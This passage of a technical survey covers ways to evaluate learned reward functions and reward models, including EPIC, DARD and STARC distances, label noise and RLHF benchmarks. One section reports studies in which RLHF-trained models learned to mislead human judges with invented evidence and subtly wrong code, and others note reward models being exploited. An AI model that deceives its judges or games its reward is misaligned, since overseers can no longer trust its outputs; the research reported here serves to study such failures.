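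The choice of trajectories matters too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took theirs from agents at different stages of training on the ground-truth reward. These include good and bad attempts at the real task but may lack the exploits an agent would find by pursuing a flawed reward. In the experiments with simulated ground-truth preferences, the researchers also fitted the simulated labeler to the same 500 trajectories they later used for evaluation, which may make those scores somewhat optimistic. The experiments with language-model labels don't have this problem.

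### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that is zero between equivalent rewards and can be computed without a trained policy. The calculation has three steps.

1. Collect a sample of transitions (steps from one state to the next) on which to compare the rewards. Gleave and colleagues call this the coverage distribution.
2. Rewrite each reward in a canonical form that removes shaping:

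$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,M$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random state, and $M$ is the average of $m$ over random starting states.

3. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over the sample and convert it to the Pearson distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Correlation ignores scale, and the second step removes the effect of shaping. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the reward of every transition that leaves $s$, and therefore also from the average of those rewards. When the formula subtracts that average, the two changes cancel. The term for $s'$ works the same way, and the last term removes constants.

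In the corridor, the average shaped reward for a jump to a random room is −0.27 from A or B and 1.73 from C, with an overall average of 0.40. The canonical value of moving from B to C is therefore

$$-0.8 + 0.9(1.73) + 0.27 - 0.9(0.40) = 0.67$$

The ground-truth reward also gives 0.67 (1 + 0.3 − 0.33 − 0.3). The other six moves match too, so the EPIC distance is 0, although the raw correlation was −0.10.

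A small distance also limits how badly an agent can do. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be optimal policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_A$ be the expected return under $R_A$. In tasks with finitely many states and actions,

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the reward. $K$ measures how well the sample covers the two policies: if they make some transition ten times as often as it appears in the sample, $K$ is at least 10.

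The guarantee is loose in practice. With rewards of +1 or −1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $K$ equal to 10, a distance of 0.05 gives an upper limit of 800 on the loss, while the largest possible loss is 200. The bound implies that the loss approaches zero as the distance does, but it isn't useful for predicting return from a typical measured distance.

The main experiment used a maze in which a moving point must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues used several methods to learn rewards from simulated data. They measured each learned reward's distance from the ground truth, then trained nine new agents on it. They also trained agents in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

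| Reward | EPIC, random runs | EPIC, random and expert runs | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Expert demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Expert demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
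| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the learned rewards, a small distance from the ground truth went with a good return in both mazes. The researchers built the Mirage reward to defeat the test. It equals the ground truth everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random runs rarely reach that spot, so they place Mirage closer to the ground truth than the preference-trained reward, but agents trained on Mirage do terribly. Adding expert runs exposes the problem because the mixed runs often get around the wall and then wander.

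A preference dataset built from the random runs would have the same limitation. Its labels could all be correct, and a model like Mirage would predict nearly every held-out answer.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's averages pair each state with states drawn at random, so they include transitions that can't happen. In the corridor, computing them requires the reward for jumping straight from A to C. A formula gives a sensible value for that jump, but a neural network hasn't been trained on one and may output anything. If a learned version of the shaped reward gives 5.2 for the jump instead of −0.8 but is correct for every possible move, its EPIC distance from the ground truth rises from 0 to 0.53, even though the robot's best policy stays the same.

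Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, raise this objection and propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It keeps the structure of EPIC but draws the next states from a model of how the environment moves:

$$C_T(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\,M_T(s,s')$$

Here $m_T(x)$ is the average reward for a random action in $x$, with the next state drawn from the model. $M_T(s,s')$ is the average reward for moving from a state the agent could reach from $s$ to one it could reach from $s'$. This last term can still pair states that are slightly too far apart for a single step, but it no longer includes impossible moves such as a robot crossing a room in one step.

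Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that reaches for a target. These results use transitions from random actions and average five repetitions:

| Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Correct on possible transitions, noise elsewhere | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression on shaped rewards | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
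| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the preference-trained reward as closer to the known reward than the regression reward, although agents trained on the preference-trained reward earn less than half as much. DARD ranks the two correctly, both with the original transitions and with an expert's. But its distances of 0.064 for the preference-trained reward and 0.050 for the regression reward are too close to show how much worse the preference-trained reward is.

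DARD needs a model of the environment and assumes that the environment won't change much after the test. It also works poorly when all the transitions near a given state have almost the same reward, because small errors in the network then outweigh the real differences. Wulfe and colleagues warn about this for robots with short time steps and smooth rewards, such as the negative distance to a goal. Many preference-learning benchmarks are like this, so an evaluator should first test DARD on a shaped copy of the ground-truth reward with a little noise added.

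### STARC

Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance that is small exactly when the two rewards lead to similar choices between policies. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics are a family of distances built in three steps.

1. Remove shaping, and take the average (written $\mathbb{E}$) over the next states $S'$ that can follow each action. One way uses the value $V^\pi$ of a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, computed separately under each reward:

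$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

2. Divide the result by its overall size, such as its root-mean-square value, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

Shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential, so the changes in reward and value cancel in the first step. Because $S'$ is always a possible next state, a wrong reward for the jump from A to C does not affect the calculation.

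Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for a policy's expected return under the two rewards, and $d$ for their STARC distance. Suppose an agent switches from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ because the learned reward $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly. The loss under the true reward is then at most

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\left(\max J_1 - \min J_1\right)\,d$$

for some constant $U$ that depends on the environment. There is also a lower bound. For a smaller positive constant $L$, there is always some switch that the learned reward approves and that loses at least $L\,(\max J_1 - \min J_1)\,d$. A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance guarantees that a bad switch exists, even if a particular training run never makes it. The proofs cover finite numbers of states and actions.

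EPIC has no such guarantee relative to the range of returns an agent can achieve. For example, two reward functions can both give an enormous value to the impossible jump from A to C, while one rewards staying in A and the other rewards staying in C. The shared value dominates both canonical forms, so the EPIC distance is close to 0 even though the two functions encourage opposite behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and computed the distance and the regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards. When all three measures used root-mean-square size, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Implementation choices can change the correlation by more than the gap between these measures. Using average absolute size instead raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and one version of EPIC that used the largest values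 had a correlation of only 0.052. The rewards were random functions rather than trained networks, so the experiment doesn't test how a network's errors affect each measure.

Estimating STARC from samples is also noisy in continuous environments. On Reacher, the estimated distance between the ground truth and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. A reward with a second, less valuable target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negated ground truth 1.71. The order is as expected, but the other distances mean little without the shaped copy's 0.90 for comparison. Anyone who reports a reward distance should also report the distance to a shaped copy of the ground truth, as a zero point, and to a random reward, as an upper reference.

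### The return of a trained policy

Most preference-learning papers skip these measures and report how well an agent trained on the learned reward scores on the true one. B-Pref divides this by the score of an agent trained directly on the true reward:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return with the learned reward}}{\text{average return with the ground-truth reward}}$$

Lee and colleagues give both agents the same pretraining, so a head start doesn't inflate the learned reward's ratio. On Meta-World tasks, they use success rates.

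The ratio can exceed 1. For door opening, Luu and colleagues report 84% success with their learned reward and 79% with the true one, a ratio of 1.06. In another experiment by Wulfe and colleagues, in which an agent dodges bouncing balls, several learned rewards gave ratios of about 1.25. Those rewards imitated a shaped version of the true reward that was easier to learn from. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't mean that the learned reward defines the task better than the true reward does. The ratio is also misleading when returns are negative. In the maze, the return was −5.6 with the preference-trained reward and −5.2 with the true one, which gives a ratio of 1.07 even though the learned reward did slightly worse.

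A low return can come from a bad reward or from an algorithm that failed to optimize a good one. Training on the ground-truth reward with the same algorithm helps separate the two. If that agent also fails, we can conclude little about the learned reward. If it succeeds, the learned reward is more likely to be the problem, although it may be correct and just harder to optimize.

A high return can mislead too. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, when it chooses C, the worst state. In their gridworld example, two rewards have the same best path beside a cliff when every move succeeds, but different best paths when the agent can slip. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, so EPIC detects a difference that no policy trained in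 the grid without slipping would show.

A policy trained alongside a learned reward can score well even when new agents trained on that reward do badly. In the maze experiment, the method that learns from demonstrations trains a policy and a reward together, and those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, close to the ground truth. New agents trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were adequate near the original policies' behaviour but misleading elsewhere. Many preference-learning methods also train the agent while the reward is still changing, so evaluators should freeze the final reward and train a new agent on it.

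### When a wrong reward still gives a good policy

Mu and colleagues avoided the D4RL datasets because agents trained on them can do well even with wrong rewards. They cite *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023), which gives the effect its name, and a 2023 benchmark paper by Shin, Dragan and Brown.

Mu and colleagues used the datasets that Choi and colleagues built to be sensitive to the reward. They changed three of them because their scripted labeler skips close pairs and they wanted to prevent every method from failing. The datasets are recordings of an agent's training, and a longer recording includes more of its later, better behaviour.

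| Task | Steps in the original dataset | Steps in *CLARIFY* |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 800,000 | 900,000 |
| Pulling a handle sideways | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Sweeping an object into a target area | 100,000 | 150,000 |

This is a reasonable way to find differences between methods, since there would be none to see if every method scored zero. But it means success rates on these tasks can't be compared with those of Choi and colleagues, and success may depend more on the recordings. On the handle task, the basic reward model with no special query selection already reached 80% success, against 99% for the ground-truth reward.

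The evaluator can measure how much the learned reward contributes by also training agents on the same data with a reward of zero everywhere, a random reward and the negated ground truth. Suppose the best of these controls scores 60, the learned reward 75 and the ground truth 80. The learned reward's normalised return is 0.94, but it adds only 15 of the 20 points that a correct reward can add. If one of the controls scored 78 instead, returns on this dataset couldn't be used to tell good rewards from bad ones.

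### How label errors reach the reward

Random and consistent label errors affect a reward model differently. Start with a labeler who follows the Bradley–Terry model but whose answers flip with probability $\epsilon$. For a true return difference $d$, the share of answers that favor the better segment is

$$p = \epsilon + \frac{1-2\epsilon}{1+e^{-d}}$$

A reward model that fits these answers will predict a difference of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of $d$:

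| True difference | Learned with no flips | With 10% flips | With 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.14 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.20 | 0.85 |

When a fraction $\epsilon$ of the answers are flipped, the learned reward differences between segments shrink, but the better segment still gets the higher reward as long as $\epsilon$ is below one half. Small differences are multiplied by about $1-2\epsilon$, and large ones cannot exceed $\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. A uniform change of scale doesn't affect correlation or reward distances. It doesn't change the best policy either, unless the training algorithm adds a fixed bonus or penalty that outweighs the smaller reward.

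The ceiling also makes the gaps between segments inconsistent. If A beats B by 5 and B beats C by 5, then A should beat C by 10, but fitting labels with 10% flips requires gaps of 2.14, 2.14 and 2.20. No set of sums satisfies all three, so the model can only approximate them. Including the flips in the formula for $P$, as in the 2017 experiments, where 10% of answers were assumed to be random, removes this conflict if the assumed rate is right. With few labels, flips also put some segments in the wrong order by chance.

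Consistent errors, which extra labels don't average out, can change how the learned reward ranks behaviours. Suppose 100 cheetah queries compare three behaviours: lying on the floor, trotting at 4 metres per second and running at 10. Ninety queries pair lying on the floor with one of the other two, and ten pair trotting with running. One labeler flips 10% of answers at random. Another makes no random errors but always prefers trotting to running, perhaps because the run looks clumsy.

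| | Random flips | Consistent preference for the trot |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Answers for the run over the trot | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour with the highest learned reward | Run | Trot |
| Normalised return of an ideal agent | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Label accuracy averages over every comparison in the session, but the agent's behaviour depends mostly on comparisons among the best options. The ten errors in the right-hand column are all in those comparisons. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't ensure that the learned reward is right if no clip showed the behaviour that the agent later discovers, as with Mirage, or if every clip allowed two explanations, as with the cheetah that leans forward whenever it runs fast.

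The walker-walk experiment with human labels in *CLARIFY* shows that mostly correct labels can still lead to a low return. Relative to the 830 earned by agents trained on the ground-truth reward, Mu and colleagues' method had a normalised return of only 0.51, despite 87% label accuracy, and OPRL had 0.32. With scripted labels, their method reached 0.96, but those runs used twice as many queries, so the labelers' mistakes may explain only part of the gap. An evaluator can find out how much by keeping the same human-labeled queries, correcting the wrong answers and training again. Any remaining gap comes from the choice or number of queries, the reward model or the training algorithm.

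## Measuring labels when the truth is a checkable answer

A robot benchmark comes with a reward function, but no formula scores every essay or piece of advice a language model writes. Developers train these models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For some questions, an evaluator can at least check whether an answer is correct. Maths problems have known solutions, programs can be run against tests, and reading questions have answer keys.

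### From segments to answers

Here, each query is a question with two answers, and the answer key replaces the segment return. Label accuracy is the share of stated preferences that favor the correct answer. Query clarity is the share of queries that a person can judge in the time allowed.

An answer key usually has only two values, right and wrong, so two right answers tie exactly, as do two wrong ones. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a random pair of its answers contains one of each with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is half of all pairs at $p = 0.5$ but only 18% at $p = 0.9$. Keys are also incomplete. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that maths keys usually ignore the intermediate steps and that no set of tests covers everything a program might do.

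Experiments with people often show one answer at a time and ask whether it is correct. Suppose a judge approves correct answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, the false-approval rate. If the judge assesses both answers in a pair separately and prefers one only when the verdicts differ, then

$$\text{clarity} = t(1-f) + (1-t)f \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{t(1-f)}{\text{clarity}}$$

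With $t = 0.7$, a rise in $f$ from 0.30 to 0.48 lowers clarity from 58% to 51% and accuracy from 84% to 72%.

### Human judges before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a rise of about that size in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which tested whether RLHF makes answers harder to judge. They recruited 35 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to judge answers to reading questions, and 10 computer science and electronic engineering students to judge programs. The readers had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), a question with two options, and the model's argument for its choice, and to judge that choice. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

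The researchers checked the readers' verdicts against an answer key made by three to five people with no time limit, and the programmers' verdicts against tests, with an average of 34 per problem. They sampled 250 questions for each task and collected verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF. For reading, they ran RLHF twice, once with a reward model trained on human judgments of this task and once with a reward model trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena.

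| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The false-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. After training with the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance.

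The judges put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). But the model for the reading task had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The wrong programs were more tangled, and they often passed the few simple tests the judges wrote.

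The programming result has a weakness. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This directly encouraged programs that would fool a hasty tester. False approvals rose even more in the reading experiment, which used Chatbot Arena votes and doesn't have this problem.

Label accuracy therefore depends on which model wrote the answers as well as on who judges them. An accuracy figure measured before training can be too high for the trained model's outputs, so the evaluator should collect new labels on those outputs. The time limit probably explains much of the high error rate before RLHF, since few people can read 3,800 words in three minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so their results don't show how much extra time would help.

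They also don't provide a clarity ratio. Judges gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted 50% as a rejection. The pay also discouraged programmers from admitting doubt. A verdict given with certainty earned $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, a less confident verdict earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. A judge with no idea would therefore average $5 by guessing and claiming certainty. To measure clarity, an evaluator should offer a "not enough time" button and pay at least as much for pressing it as a guess would earn on average.

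### Judges who can question the model

More time and a chance to ask questions don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After their first answer to a question, they could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and then revise their answer. They spent about seven minutes per question.

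The model's own answer was correct on three of each person's four questions, so anyone who always accepted it would have scored 75%. People's label accuracy was 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, still significantly below the model alone.

People were much less accurate when the model's answer was wrong, which the average doesn't show. Recchia and colleagues counted 72 cases in which someone reached the right answer although the model's answer was wrong. Each person had one such question, so that is 72 of 192, or 38%. The overall score then implies an accuracy of about 82% when the model was right. The 38% somewhat overstates how well people did, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation.

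Half of the participants first read arguments for both options. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they did better when the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the incorrect ones.

AI judges can have the same weakness. *OSReward* (2026) tested them on records of AI agents doing computer tasks and found that 88% of their errors were false approvals. The judges did worse on long tasks because they were given only the last five screenshots, which often aren't enough to confirm that a long task is complete. On tasks longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 and the false-approval rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37.

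Some apparent labeling errors come from the answer key. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), AI judges looked for any factual error in an answer, but the automatic marking checked only whether the answer repeated one planted false claim. People reviewed 25 of the judges' apparent false alarms and confirmed none. In 22 cases the judge had caught a different error, in two the marking was wrong, and one was unclear. Labelers therefore need to be asked the same question that the key is used to check.

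### How reward-model benchmarks set their labels

Reward-model benchmarks consist of questions, each with answers that the builders have labeled as better or worse. A reward model's score is the share of questions on which it ranks the better answer highest. Many of these labels don't come from an answer key.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use several sources of labels in one benchmark:

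| Domain | Questions | Source of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI models judge each answer and must agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | An AI judge with written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Altered prompts produce the off-topic answers |
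| Ties | 102 | Manual check |

Only the instruction and maths questions, 18% of the total, have labels that resemble an answer key. Outside the ties domain, each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. These scores aren't comparable with accuracy on pairs. A reward model that ranks the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

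The ties domain contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one and treats the correct answers as tied, meaning that the spread among their scores is smaller than the gap between correct and wrong answers.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that keeps human votes separate from answer keys. One part has 16,038 votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. The other has 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers. Each pair in the second part contains one right and one wrong response from the same model, so the errors are ones the model made without being asked to.

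Tasks in which an AI agent plans and uses software tools over many turns may have no simple answer key. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of records from such tasks. Three AI judges score each record from 1 to 5, and the median becomes its score. If the scores differ by two or more points, or the judges disagree about a critical fault, an additional review follows. A separate AI judge then compares the two records in each pair directly and must confirm which is better.

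Two people independently audited 291 of these pairs. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for safety refusals. The paper doesn't report how often their choices matched the AI-made labels, so the audit is only indirect evidence that the labels are correct. The best AI judge in the main tests averaged 70%, and several judges did worse than chance on records longer than 32,000 tokens.

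### Discarded pairs

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of questions about images. One set of its candidates consisted of 3,785 pairs of answers that four small AI models had all misjudged, according to the existing labels. People checked these pairs and removed those with wrong labels, two wrong answers, differences only in style, or poor images, which left 932. When several judges all disagree with a label, the label itself is therefore worth rechecking.

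| Benchmark | What the builders discard | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2*, factuality | Answers on which the two AI judges disagree | Higher |
| Frick and colleagues, votes | Ties | Higher |
| Frick and colleagues, answer keys | Prompts with under 10% or over 90% correct answers, with some exceptions | Unclear |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Records still ambiguous after review, and pairs whose label fails the final check | Higher |
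| *VL-RewardBench* | Wrong labels, two wrong answers, style-only differences | Higher, but the selection of hard pairs lowers scores |

Suppose 30 of 100 pairs are disputed, and a reward model matches the label on 80% of the clear pairs and 55% of the disputed ones. Its score is 72.5% on all the pairs and 80% after the builders drop the disputed ones. The filtered benchmark has more reliable labels, but it no longer represents the pairs the reward model will handle in training. Publishing the number of discarded pairs, and the reason for discarding each one, would let readers judge how selective the benchmark is.

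### A reward model in place of the truth

Another approach is to treat one reward model, called the gold model, as the truth. Because it can score any answer, it plays the same role as the known reward in the robot benchmarks. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. They used each in turn as the gold model and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it. They then trained a language model on each copy and compared its improvement, as scored by the gold model, with that of a language model trained directly on the gold model.

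Gold models make controlled experiments easy to run, but "wrong" means only that one learned model disagrees with another. All ten models here started from the same language model, so they may make the same mistakes. If the gold model and a copy both overrate long answers, the experiment won't detect the error.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts results

Reward models are commonly used for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, and benchmark accuracy better predicts how well they work for best-of-N selection. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to train the language model, which may start to write answers unlike any in the benchmark.

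| Work | Reward models | Outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 | Best-of-16 selection | 0.87 |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10 | Best-of-N selection | 0.75 (ranks) |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10 | Reinforcement learning | 0.61 (ranks) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Human votes after training | 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Gold reward after reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (ranks) |

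The 0.77 and the results below 0.4 conflict less than they appear to, because the approximate 95% intervals overlap widely: 0.22 to 0.95 around 0.77, with nine reward models, and −0.19 to 0.78 around 0.4, with thirteen. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine models, so the best measure's correlation is probably higher than it would be on new models. They trained the language model on a fixed set of ranked answers, which gives it fewer chances to exploit the reward model. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with their human votes.

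Malik and colleagues found that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on their benchmark led to similar results after reinforcement learning. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a reason to expect such failures. During training, the reward model scores only the current model's answers to the training prompts, and these prompts and answers may differ from those in the benchmark. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better model after training, and that the reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more.

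Two reward models can have nearly the same accuracy but opposite effects on the language models trained with them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Both reward models explain their choices, and the researchers checked how often a correct choice came with a faulty reason, such as praising an answer's bullet points instead of its empathy.

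| Correct choices with a faulty reason | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 62.4% | 36.9% |

A language model could learn to add bullet points to score well with such a judge, which would explain the collapse. But another AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each explanation matched them. It gave its own explanations the highest marks of all the models tested, so some of the measured faults may just be differences from how it reasons.

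Shang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which applies even when a reward model has no hidden bias. Suppose the reward model scores a language model's answers 0.5 on average, but scores a wrong answer 0.4 and a right one 0.3. Ranking accuracy counts this as an error. But training generally makes below-average answers less likely, including this wrong one, so the error does little harm unless the right answer was among the best available. Now suppose the wrong answer scores 0.7 and the right one 0.8. The ranking is correct, but if the language model produces the wrong answer much more often, training can get stuck on it for a long time. Shang and colleagues prove these effects in a simplified setting with one prompt. An accuracy measure that ignores the first kind of error usually predicted results better, though its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

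Benchmark scores don't always predict even the results of best-of-N selection. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that higher scores on its benchmark went with larger gains in maths and code, and *VL-RewardBench* reported a correlation above 0.9 on a set of image questions. But *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmark rank didn't predict best-of-N rank for its image-and-text reward models. Two of them tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging whether answers described things missing from the image. Retraining a reward model on the language model's own checked mistakes reduced such errors in captions by 5.1 points, but lowered the reward model's benchmark scores.

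Benchmark accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to reject poor reward models and to choose one for best-of-N selection on similar questions. For reinforcement learning, a better test uses the training prompts, with answers from the model being trained, followed by at least a short training run.

### When disagreement need not be error

An answer key can settle whether a proof is valid, but not whether a condolence letter is too formal. People can disagree about tone, usefulness or values without either side being wrong. In Frick and colleagues' data, the best panel of AI judges matched only 68.6% of individual human votes, yet its ranking of 20 language models had a correlation of 0.965 with the ranking from those votes. The panel had captured the voters' average taste. Some of the votes it disagreed with were probably careless, but many may have reflected different tastes.

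Correctness is also an incomplete substitute for preference. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes predicted later human votes better than accuracy on answer keys did. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the correct label depends on the individual user. Its rank correlations with results were weak (0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning) but higher than those of the two other personalized benchmarks tested.

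The main argument for scoring subjective labels anyway is that many preferences rest on facts. One reader in the 2024 RLHF experiment agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented, and would presumably have withdrawn that approval on learning they were false. A developer may also have a written policy, such as when to refuse a request, and can reasonably measure whether labelers apply it. Without any check, careless labels also go into training unnoticed.

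Scoring labelers against an answer key is hardest to justify when the key is a majority vote. If 60% of people prefer a warm answer and 40% a brief one, a majority key marks the 40% as wrong even if everyone answered sincerely. Labelers who lose pay for such "errors" have a reason to guess what others would say, which raises measured accuracy but hides the disagreement. Removing disputed pairs makes the score cleaner, but the benchmark no longer tests the reward model on value judgments.

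Evaluators would do better to score labels for accuracy only where an answer key or written policy exists, and to name the one they used. For other pairs, they can report how the votes split and how often people make the same choice when asked again. They can then compare a reward model's predictions with the split. If 60 of 100 people prefer the warmer of two answers, a model that predicts 60% has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.67, while one that predicts 95% has a loss of 1.23. Scoring against the majority vote would give both models the same accuracy, because both favor the answer most people chose.
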